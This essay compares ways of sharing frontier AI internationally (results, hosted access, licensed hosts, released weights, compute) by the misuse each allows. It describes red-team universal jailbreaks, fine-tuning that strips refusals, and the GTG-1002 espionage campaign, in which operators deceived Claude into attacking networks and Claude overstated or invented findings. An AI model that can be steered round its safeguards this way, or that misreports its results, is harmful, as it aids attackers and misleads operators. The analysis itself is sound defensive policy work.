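# Ways of sharing frontier AI between countries and the misuse each allows

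## What can be shared and how misuse exposure is judged

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, able to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Few organisations can build one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Most countries will therefore get frontier AI from a company or government elsewhere, if they get it at all. That supplier must decide whether to share chips, a login, a copy of the model, or only the work the model produces.

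The choice of what to share affects how much harm a recipient could do. Misuse exposure is how much harmful capability a way of sharing makes available to recipients beyond what they could already obtain.

### From chips to outputs

Developers train and run AI models on compute, meaning specialised chips or time on them. They collect and filter a vast amount of text, images and other data, then use it to train a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of each connection when the network makes mistakes, and the learned strengths are called weights. The first and largest round, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A second round, post-training, makes the raw model useful and trains it to refuse certain requests. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning,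 at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model to handle medical notes, but an attacker might use the same method to undo the refusals.

Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the training data or methods. Some developers also publish data and code, which helps a recipient study or rebuild the model but adds little for someone who only wants to use it.

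Most people never handle a model's weights and instead use a system built around them. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. The provider runs the system, and users send requests and receive outputs. A developer can still use these outputs to copy part of the model's capability by training another model on them, which is called distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

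A provider can share at several points along this chain, which gives five modes.

| Mode | What the recipient gets | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | Finished work, such as a report or a repaired program | The provider or its partner, whose staff alone instruct the model |
| Hosted access | Use of the model over a network, through an application or programming interface (API) | The provider, which keeps the weights |
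| Licensed host | Use of the model through an approved body in another country | That body, which holds a copy of the weights |
| Released weights | The weights, free for anyone to download | Anyone with enough hardware |
| Compute | Chips, or time on them | The recipient, with whatever model it has or can train |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives security professionals it has checked fuller use of the company's models, has a category for results-only sharing. A security firm may run the model on a customer's behalf, provided the customer never prompts the model and receives only deliverables that the firm's staff have reviewed. The more careful end of hosted access is what Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, calls structured access, which lets people use a model within rules that the provider enforces. Vetted access offers stronger or less restricted capability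 to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.

Compute differs from the other things that can be shared because it is an ingredient of AI, not a model. Its misuse exposure depends on which models the recipient can find or build. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) lists the American NAIRR, the British AIRR and the European Union's EuroHPC as examples of public investment in computing for AI, all of them national or regional so far.

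### A capability with two uses

Some frontier model abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both protective and harmful ends. Finding flaws in software is the clearest current case. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

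The maintainers of those programs have since patched these flaws. An attacker who got the same findings first could have used them to break in, and the work up to that point would have looked identical. A provider monitoring the conversation therefore has little evidence of the user's intent. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) described this difficulty in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, before models were very good at the task. They noted that asking a model to find vulnerabilities is not in itself misuse, so a monitor has to separate legitimate from malicious uses of the same request.

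Anthropic responded by restricting the model to a group of large technology and finance firms and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Its security researchers argued that attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if frontier labs are careless about release, and that defenders should gain it in the long term. The long-term claim is a forecast from a company that sells the access, but the short-term risk is enough to make it matter who receives such a capability first.

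### Five questions for every mode

1. What can the recipient make the system do?
2. Can the recipient remove the safeguards?
3. Does the provider see the use?
4. Can the provider withdraw it?
5. Can the recipient pass it on?

The choice of model does not settle the first question, because the permitted uses of the same model can differ between customers. Under the verification programme, Anthropic lets a penetration-testing firm develop exploits with the same models that a customer in the lowest tier may use only for defensive work.

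Safeguards are measures against harmful use, and the answer to the second question depends on where they are located. Trained refusals are in the weights, so a copy includes them, but the recipient can fine-tune them away. Input and output filters and account monitoring are part of the surrounding system, so a copy of the weights comes without them. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that this too can override the safeguards, even when the customer means no harm.

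Monitoring how a model is used and withdrawing it both depend on who operates the machines it runs on. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that after releasing a model's weights, a developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. This admission carries weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself. Kapoor and colleagues note that a specialised hosting company knows which models it is serving, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with it. Withdrawal is harder. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release, because every existing copy keeps working even if download sites delist the model, which deters only casual users.

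The fifth question is whether recipients can pass on what they receive, which increases the exposure identified by the other questions. Stripping the safeguards from a large model takes skill, but only one person has to do it. Tse and colleagues stress that a single altered copy, once published, can reach many users who could not have made it. Customers of a hosted model can also pass things on by sharing a login, reselling the service or distilling the outputs, although the provider has some chance of noticing.

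### Marginal risk

These answers are of little use unless we also know what the recipient could do without the sharing. Marginal risk is the risk that sharing adds to what already exists. For example, an open-weight model that recites facts about a pathogen duplicates an existing risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure that draws on threat modelling in computer security. The analyst first identifies the threat and who might carry it out, then establishes how much of that risk exists without the model and which defences already address it. The analyst next looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, then asks how easily defences could adapt, and finally states the assumptions. They assessed seven earlier misuse studies against this procedure and found six incomplete.

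In their two worked cases, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent and low for automated vulnerability detection. The image models ran on a laptop or phone, users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and there were few plausible defences. For vulnerability detection, attackers already had tools that did similar work, defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and nobody had shown that criminals were using open models for this purpose.

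That second finding, from February 2024, is now outdated. It rested on the paper's stated assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Two years later, Anthropic described models that could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The procedure still works, but its results need updating as models improve.

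How much misuse risk sharing adds also depends on the baseline. Releasing a model's weights may add a great deal compared with web search, but less compared with hosted access to the same model, particularly if the hosted safeguards are easy to evade. A third baseline is what other developers have already released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated, on evidence up to December 2025, that leading closed models were less than one year ahead of the best open-weight ones. On that estimate, withholding a capability from someone who can run open models mostly delays them by months, which may still be long enough to patch the important systems.

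The third baseline shifts with every release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' safety policies, reports that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy allows the company to justify deployment by its marginal risk relative to competitors. If every developer reasons this way, each release can be used to justify the next. Ten successive releases that each raised some risk by 10% over the previous level would bring it to about 2.6 times where it started, even if no single increase looked alarming. A government judging a proposal therefore needs a limit on total risk as well as an estimate of the added risk.

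### Three kinds of recipient

Recipients differ greatly in what they could already obtain, so the same act of sharing carries a different marginal risk for each. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight release, recommends that a release committee list the classes of actor affected and report each class's probability of access under restriction and under release. The difference between the two probabilities is the decision's effect on access. The study also warns that release can narrow the gap between strong and weak actors while raising the total amount of dangerous capability.

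A government has money for chips and staff who can fine-tune a large model, so it is hardly limited by hardware or skill. It may also already have capable hackers, which lowers the marginal risk of giving it a model that finds security flaws. But a government could misuse a model as a matter of policy, and a foreign company that discovers this can do little beyond cutting off supply. Allies have long dealt with such worries by grading one another. Belfield compares a joint AI project to the F-35 fighter programme, which places partner countries in three tiers that reflect their financial contribution, how much technology they receive and when they get access.

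A vetted institution, such as a power company, a hospital group or a security firm, is identifiable and has something to lose, so the danger is less that it turns hostile than that an employee does or that somebody steals its credentials. Providers have been quick to give such institutions access. In June 2026 Anthropic added 150 organisations to the roughly 50 already in Project Glasswing, including operators in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. A drawback of vetting is that private companies help to decide which defenders get the best tools, the point made in the headline of Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

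The provider knows nothing about an anonymous individual. Most such people are harmless and many of the rest lack skill, but a capable model can add most to what people in this group could do alone. Identity checks move people out of the group. An independent researcher who shows Anthropic a government-issued photo ID can apply for the lowest of its three cyber tiers, while the two higher tiers admit only organisations. Releasing the weights is the only way of sharing a model that gives an anonymous person everything it gives a government, at least in principle.

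### Available and usable

Researchers have long preferred a finer scale than sorting models into open and closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on a rigorous risk assessment. These scales describe what a developer makes available, but Solaiman and colleagues argue that what people can do with a model, good or bad, also depends on whether they can use it. They divide usability into resourcing (the hardware and money a user needs), technical usability (the interfaces, tools and skill involved) and utility, which includes whether the model works well in the user's language.

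Their figures from early 2025 show how wide the gap can be. Running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips with the weights compressed, and twelve at the original precision with the longest inputs. The chips alone cost between $200,000 and $300,000. DeepSeek v3, also open-weight, needed chips worth about $256,000, yet anyone could use it through DeepSeek's own API for $1.10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output. Most people who used the model therefore had good reason to use a hosted service, where the operator could monitor what they did.

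Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial compute and expertise. This barrier reduces the misuse exposure from released weights, but it is getting weaker. Users can rent chips by the hour instead of buying them, and small distilled versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model have already run on a personal computer. A closed model can also be more dangerous than an open one in the hands of some recipients if it is easier to use. A well-designed chat window requires no technical skill, and people used early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to generate malicious code.

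The split between open and closed models also hides differences among closed models. A ministry served by a licensed host, a hospital with a vetted login and a customer who receives only a finished report all count as users of a closed model, but how much the provider sees and controls of their use differs greatly. A ministry that downloads open weights but lacks the chips to run them gains very little until someone supplies the compute.

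## Sharing only results and finished products

The most restrictive way to share a frontier model is to let nobody else use it and hand over only what it produces, such as an answer, a dataset, a repaired program, a candidate drug or a tool built for a single job. A country that receives a vaccine design this way needs no AI chips or account with an AI company, and it cannot use the design to write malware. But whoever runs the model decides which questions it works on.

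### From question to release

The holder of the model chooses a question, either its own or one from a recipient. Its staff run the model and check whether the result is correct. Before sharing anything, they consider whether the result could do harm, who should have it, in how much detail and when.

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, shows how much work the checking takes. Claude models produce candidate flaws, and six outside security firms try to reproduce them, judge their severity and write reports for the maintainers of the code. Anthropic's public tally (2026) listed 37,966 candidates by 2 November. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 94% of those as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and fixed 629 of the flaws.

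Human review is the slowest step, and Anthropic sent nearly two-thirds of those reports (3,225) straight to maintainers without the outside firms' check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for unreviewed findings. A software project can discard a false alarm, but skipping review would be riskier for results whose errors or dangers are harder to spot. Delay can also make a report redundant. VulnCheck, a security company that went through Anthropic's published findings, counted 18 flaws that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

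Anthropic now offers free, periodic scans by its strongest models to open-source projects that sign up, as described in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers receive findings about their own code without needing access to the models.

Until release, the answers to the five questions are reassuring for this mode. The recipient cannot control the model or change its safeguards, and the holder sees every request and output and can stop at any time. After release, the holder cannot see what people do with a dataset or design, take it back, or stop them copying it. The review before release is therefore the holder's only chance to prevent harm.

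A finished tool is harder to review than a finished answer because the recipient can run it on questions the holder never saw, so the holder has to consider everything it could produce before releasing it. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, described how they had used their own molecule-designing software to design toxic molecules as an exercise for a security conference. The software proposed 40,000 of them in under six hours.

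### The AlphaFold cases

AlphaFold, a family of AI systems from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It is a specialist system, not a frontier model, but Google DeepMind has shared it in enough ways to allow a comparison.

The AlphaFold Database shares only AlphaFold's results, as ready-made structure predictions for proteins listed in UniProt, a public catalogue. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, the bioinformatics institute of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, launched it in July 2021. Version 6 holds more than 241 million predictions (EMBL-EBI, *AlphaFold Database release notes*), and the database has over 3.4 million users in 190 countries (EMBL, *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*). Users can look up one protein on the website or download the data through file transfer, Google Cloud or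 an API (Bordin, 2026, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*).

This works because the catalogue of known proteins is finite, so the holders could list the questions in advance. But proteins often act in groups called complexes, and 241 million proteins can form about 29 quadrillion pairs. The database added complexes only in March 2026, after users had made the need clear. The update added 1.7 million high-confidence predictions and offered 18 million less certain ones separately. Scientists who could run AlphaFold themselves had been predicting complexes since 2021, when Google DeepMind published a version for that purpose with its weights.

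The database was therefore never the only way to use AlphaFold. Its popularity shows that shared results are useful, but it is weak evidence that they can replace access to the model.

AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. There are too many combinations to compute in advance, so Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, its sister company in drug discovery, offered a free server where researchers could submit their own molecules for non-commercial work, with a daily limit and a restricted choice of small molecules. The paper came out without the code, and hundreds of scientists objected in an open letter that this kept them from testing the model or building on it. In November 2024 Google DeepMind published the code and began giving the weights to academics who applied, at its discretion and for non-commercial use.

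| | AlphaFold Database | AlphaFold 3 server | AlphaFold 3 weights on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the recipient make the system do? | Nothing; it looks up finished predictions | Predict structures for its own molecules, within limits | Predict structures for its own molecules, on its own machines |
| Can it remove the safeguards? | There are none on the data | No | Yes; the limits are mostly legal terms |
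| Does the provider see the use? | Visits and downloads only | Every submission | No |
| Can the provider withdraw it? | It can delete entries but not copies | Yes | It can end the licence but not erase the copy |
| Can the recipient pass it on? | Yes, and the licence allows it | The predictions, under conditions | Easily, though the terms forbid it |

Commercial interests also shaped these choices, since Isomorphic Labs designs drugs with the same technology. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a limit on a model is meant for safety or to protect a business.

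Removing predictions from the database does little to limit access to them. Version 6 follows a newer edition of UniProt, so it leaves out 39 million predictions that were in version 4. Anyone who downloaded version 4 still has them.

With enough of a model's results, others can train a new model that has some of the same ability. In 2022 researchers at Meta trained a protein-design model on 12 million structures that AlphaFold had predicted, which is close to distillation. The AlphaFold database's licence permits this, but the terms of the AlphaFold 3 server forbid using its predictions to train a similar system. A holder that releases hundreds of millions of predictions may be helping others to build their own model, whereas a single report gives them almost nothing to train on.

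### Security proofs for 123 libraries

With most results, the recipient has to trust the holder or repeat the work some other way. A biologist who needs to be sure of a predicted structure still has to do an experiment. Mathematical proofs are an exception, because a simple program can check a proof that was very hard to find.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that used this property. Formal verification means proving that a program behaves as specified. A proof can cover every input in a stated range, while an ordinary test tries only some inputs. The work usually takes experts years, so few projects have been formally verified.

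Anthropic started with OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries by feeding them huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It restated the existing tests as mathematical properties requiring that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the test program exit normally, with no crash or memory error. Claude then wrote proofs in the language of a proof checker called Rocq, whose small trusted core verified them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points (places where a test feeds data into a library) and took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their length at about 180 million lines. That is too much for a person to read, but no one needs to read the proofs because Rocq checks them.

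These proofs cover only a single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V, one family of processor, and running in a simplified model of Linux. A hospital running the same library on an Intel server gets some reassurance but no guarantee. The recipient also depends on whoever chose which property to prove. A proof that a program never crashes does not show that it keeps patient records private, and a hospital worried about leaks would have to ask someone to prove that separately.

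Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs, which complicates publication. Anthropic's release includes proofs for programs that needed no changes. A proof for a repaired program is riskier to publish early, because comparing the repaired version with the old one shows where the flaw was. Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of programs it could not prove safe. A failed proof may only mean that the proof was hard, but an attacker could use the list as a modest hint about where to look.

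### When a fix shows attackers the flaw

Hints of this kind have become much more valuable. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a case from August 2026, when Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml, received a private report of a flaw that an AI model had found. He told his AI agent only roughly which part of the code to examine. The agent found several related problems and built a working attack on a local test server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy then posted the fix publicly so that others could review it, and about ten minutes later his web server's logs showed somebody probing for the same weakness.

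The ten minutes are weaker evidence than they look, because automated scanners constantly try common weaknesses on web servers. The attack built in under a minute is stronger evidence, since Madhavapeddy ran it himself. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, highlighted the consequence for open-source projects, which rely on keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready. If a rumour is enough to find the flaw, a short period of secrecy protects them much less than it used to.

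*Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google has uncovered an AI framework designed for that purpose. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), published in an investment firm's newsletter, describes a campaign against a print-management server. One operator used a cheap open-weight model to direct a few hundred AI agents at two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents started with an empty workspace and made their first break-in in under four hours, and the campaign eventually reached 395 organisations in 48 countries. A company that keeps its own model private can therefore still supply the starting point for an attack that someone completes with another model.

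Defenders are far slower. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) covers a Moody's study that found a median time of 87 days to patch a known exploited flaw. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Based on the Moody's figure, more than half of the affected systems could still be vulnerable then. But waiting longer would leave defenders uninformed while attackers study the patch, which is already public. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic is shortening its usual deadline for telling defenders about an unfixed flaw from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

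Anthropic gives away very little when it publishes a hash of a finding it intends to report. The hash is a short string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work backwards from it to the flaw, but once the description is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the description hasn't changed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the project's name and the type of bug stay hidden until the disclosure window closes. That looks like a sensible precaution, since Madhavapeddy's agent needed only a rough location.

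Unpublished findings are also dangerous if stolen. A company that searches the world's software for flaws ends up with a list of thousands that nobody has fixed, and a thief would learn more from that list than from months of using an ordinary model. Sharing only results keeps the model away from recipients but depends heavily on the holder's security.

### Hazardous research

A patch protects the people who install it, but some research findings could help an attacker while offering everyone else little protection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk of harm from spreading true information. Biologists had a well-known argument over one before modern AI.

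In December 2011 a US government advisory board on biosecurity asked two teams studying bird flu to publish their conclusions without the methods. The details would go only to people who needed them for public health, but no system existed to decide who those people were or to send them the details securely. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its advice, and both were published that year.

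The board stepped in after the scientists had finished the work and talked about it, so it had only poor options. An AI developer can do better by screening questions before running the model. Screening will not catch everything, because research sometimes produces a dangerous answer to an innocent question. A developer that wants to share such answers with a few trusted bodies needs to choose those bodies and set up a secure way to reach them before the first such answer appears.

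### Harmless answers that add up

Reviewers usually check one item at a time, so they can miss dangers that appear only when items are combined. In 2017 Strava, a fitness app, published a world map of its users' exercise routes. A single jogger's route revealed very little, but together the routes traced the outlines of military bases abroad. Governments have long known about this problem, and American rules allow officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if the collection reveals something sensitive that the separate facts do not.

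Somebody who wants a forbidden result from a model can likewise split the request into ordinary questions, have several people or organisations ask them, and assemble the replies. Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impossible, because twenty released answers form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a thousand form nearly half a million pairs.

A holder can keep a record of everything it has released and judge each new answer against the whole record. Sharing only results makes this easier, because the holder might take on a few dozen projects a year instead of answering millions of prompts a day. But the record doesn't include competitors' releases or the scientific literature, which a recipient could combine with the holder's answers. Recipients' own models make the problem worse, because a recipient whose model can fill in the gaps needs fewer pieces from other sources.

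### What recipients give up

A country that receives only results and finished products cannot ask a question privately. A health ministry that wants help with a suspected outbreak has to describe it to a foreign company, perhaps before telling its own public. The recipient also cannot adapt the model to a local language or to records that must legally stay in the country. It has to wait for the model's holder to get to its problem, as users of the AlphaFold Database had to wait for protein complexes.

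Supporters of this mode can reply that most countries have more urgent needs than a model of their own. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note that only 17% of the targets under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals are on track for 2030. They judge that funding both basic digital infrastructure and AI applications aimed at those goals is promising, low-risk and possible to start now. In a summary of that report, Clare, Manning and Dennis write that AI could help in healthcare, education and agriculture, and that defensive applications probably carry fewer risks than other things a country might share. A new drug or a better seed also helps people who have no computer or reliable internet connection.

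The case for sharing only finished results is strongest for needs that many countries share and can state openly. One good malaria drug serves dozens of countries, and none of them loses anything by saying it wants one. The case is weaker for farming advice, because a farmer needs to know what is eating the crop in a particular field this week, and someone has to run a model to answer. An app that sends each question to a company's model is hosted access with a narrow interface, and it carries the same risks, even if it looks like a finished product. Nobody has measured what share of needs finished results could meet, so the claim that they would meet most needs is a guess.

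Dennis and colleagues also describe countries' wish to shape the technology themselves, which sharing only finished results does little to satisfy. India, for example, has made building its own applications on open-source models a core part of its national AI programme. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to put pressure on recipients. Sharing results limits this pressure, because a supplier can close an account overnight but cannot take back a dataset or drug formula that a country already has. The supplier can still withhold future results, which matters less to a country that needed one vaccine than to one that wants a steady stream of research.

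## Hosted access to a model the developer keeps

With hosted access, people ask a frontier model their own questions, and the model runs on computers run by the developer or a partner cloud company. A health ministry with a suspected outbreak no longer has to persuade a foreign company to work on its problem, but it still has to send that company the question.

Users choose what to ask, but the developer keeps most other control over the model. It can read their questions, block answers, change the rules quickly and close accounts. The risk of misuse therefore depends on how well the developer uses these powers and how much of the model's ability users can copy from its answers.

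### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the careful form of this arrangement its name and set out two aims for it. The first is to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm. The second is to prevent users from getting around the restrictions by modifying the model or building their own version of it. The first aim depends on the second, because anyone who can retrain a model can remove its restrictions.

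A developer can build restrictions into the software or into the procedure for getting access. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, which would probably make the model worse at innocent medical questions too. Or it could ask customers what they want the model for and turn away those who plan to diagnose patients.

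Hosting suits both aims because it lets people use a model without receiving its weights, which they could copy. Laboratories that print DNA to order work similarly. They send customers the DNA but not the printer, and they can screen each order.

Publishing only part of a model does not give the developer the same control as hosting it. Microsoft researchers released DialoGPT, a 2019 chatbot whose replies were often offensive, but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, though anyone who found a substitute online would have the whole chatbot. Shevlane argues that no level of disclosure allows only good uses of a model, whereas a host can decide on each request and change its mind later.

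One objection to structured access is that it gives a few companies power over a technology everyone needs. Shevlane replies that companies could hand decisions about access to other bodies, or that governments could regulate the companies. Governments have since become involved, but the American government's involvement may not reassure a user in Singapore or Germany.

### From sign-up to suspension

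Providers usually layer several safeguards, starting with identity checks. They ask most customers for little more than contact and payment details, but ask for more when someone wants a stronger or less restricted model. Weak identity checks undermine the later safeguards, because a banned user can open another account.

The next safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests, but the model has little information beyond the conversation, half of which the user writes. For example, it cannot check with an employer whether a user works in security.

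Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check requests on the way in and answers on the way out. Someone who gets the main model to help with misuse still has to get the answer past the filter. The developer can also adjust a filter without retraining the model, so it can offer one model under different rules. In June 2026, Anthropic offered one model as both Mythos 5, for approved organisations, and Fable 5, a more restricted version for the public. Anthropic expected to block penetration testing and exploit development on Fable 5, although security professionals do both every day. It reasoned that legitimate and harmful uses differ only in who is doing the work and who authorised it.

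To monitor for misuse, the provider reviews many requests together, often after the model has answered them. An account used to ask about thirty companies' servers in a week deserves a closer look, even though each question may be routine on its own. The provider needs to keep records of requests to do this, so customers have to accept that a foreign company, and perhaps its government, can read what they ask.

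The last layer is suspension. It takes effect quickly once the provider decides to act, but the user keeps every answer already received.

Layered safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose refusals, filters and monitoring each miss one harmful request in ten. If the misses are unrelated, only one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three. If the same trick defeats both refusals and filters, only monitoring is left to catch it, and as many as one in a hundred could get through.

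### When customers may fine-tune

To fine-tune a hosted model, a customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version and runs it on its own machines. Shevlane saw this as a way to allow authorised changes without handing over the model. A country that wants a model to work well in its own language has a good reason to ask for fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals as well as add skills. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than a dollar. They also found that training on harmless examples could weaken refusals even when the user didn't intend it, though to a lesser degree.

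When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the provider can still filter and monitor its use and suspend access. It can also inspect the training examples and test the altered model before deploying it. But harmful training data doesn't always look harmful, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, lists fine-tuning services among the kinds of access that may add hard-to-fix weaknesses. A cautious provider might offer fine-tuning only on its weaker models, or only to vetted customers.

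### How long the safeguards hold

AISI's experts pose as attackers and try to get answers that a company's rules forbid. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of this work. In every system they tested, the experts found a universal jailbreak, which is a way around the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

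The effort needed to defeat safeguards had risen sharply, however. AISI tested two leading models, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

That comparison shows the safeguards at their best, because biological misuse is among the areas companies defend most heavily. Other recent models fell to simple, widely known attacks, and the same model's safeguards were often much easier to defeat on other subjects. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, and in data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into defending its models,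 so a government judging a proposal should ask about the particular provider's defences.

The 2026 results show no clear improvement. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including those in which the model acts over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from testing how effective the final version was. The six hours for cyber requests and the seven for biological ones are not directly comparable, so they do not show that safeguards have weakened.

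Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, the difficulty of an attack depends less on scarce skill and more on computing time and how many attempts the provider allows before it notices.

Needing a day of expert work to find a jailbreak would hardly hinder an intelligence service but may be enough to stop a lone amateur, unless someone who has found one passes it on. A host that learns of a jailbreak can fix it for every user at once, whereas a developer that has released its weights can't patch the copies other people run. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can give defenders time between learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it cheaply, though defenders still have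 to use that time to fix weaknesses.

How much a jailbreak matters also depends on what it lets users do. Shortly before the US government forced Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026, someone reported a way round the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could reproduce the one working exploit in the report. By that account, the safeguards had failed but the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, although it says it reviewed the evidence with the government.

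### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group of spies using its coding agent, Claude Code. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The spies targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the campaign the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyber attack at scale outside a laboratory.

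The operators built software that directed Claude through the attack, and they deceived it into treating the work as defensive security testing. Claude surveyed the targets' networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected login details and moved from machine to machine. It then sorted the stolen data and wrote up what it had done. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points.

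Few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work by hand. They used mostly unsophisticated open-source software, but the coordination and the number of targets they could attack at once were new.

Anthropic investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. It published a report on the campaign in November.

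The case supports hosted access in one important respect, because Anthropic noticed the misuse. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own servers, no developer would have had records to examine or accounts to close. Victims might have discovered the intrusions separately without learning that they belonged to one campaign. Anthropic could also use what it learned to improve its monitoring.

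But the case also shows that protection can come late. Claude's trained refusals failed because the model could not check the cover story. Monitoring caught the group only after it had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Closing the accounts did not return any stolen data or stop the group from switching to another model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding from March 2026 that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network cost about £65 with the best public models. At that price, an attacker loses little when a provider closes an account, unless identity checks make it hard to open another.

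The provider caught the GTG-1002 campaign, so monitoring can work, but how often it works is unknown because nobody can count the campaigns that providers missed.

A state-backed group with its own hackers used Claude, a foreign company's model, even though the company could watch what it did. Presumably Claude was enough better for the job than anything the group could run privately to justify the risk of discovery. As open-weight models improve, fewer attackers will accept that risk, and monitoring will mainly catch the careless ones.

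### Vetted access and Project Glasswing

GTG-1002 succeeded by lying about what it was doing. Under vetted access, the developer tries to check such claims before giving a user the strongest capabilities. The best-documented example is Project Glasswing, which opened in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

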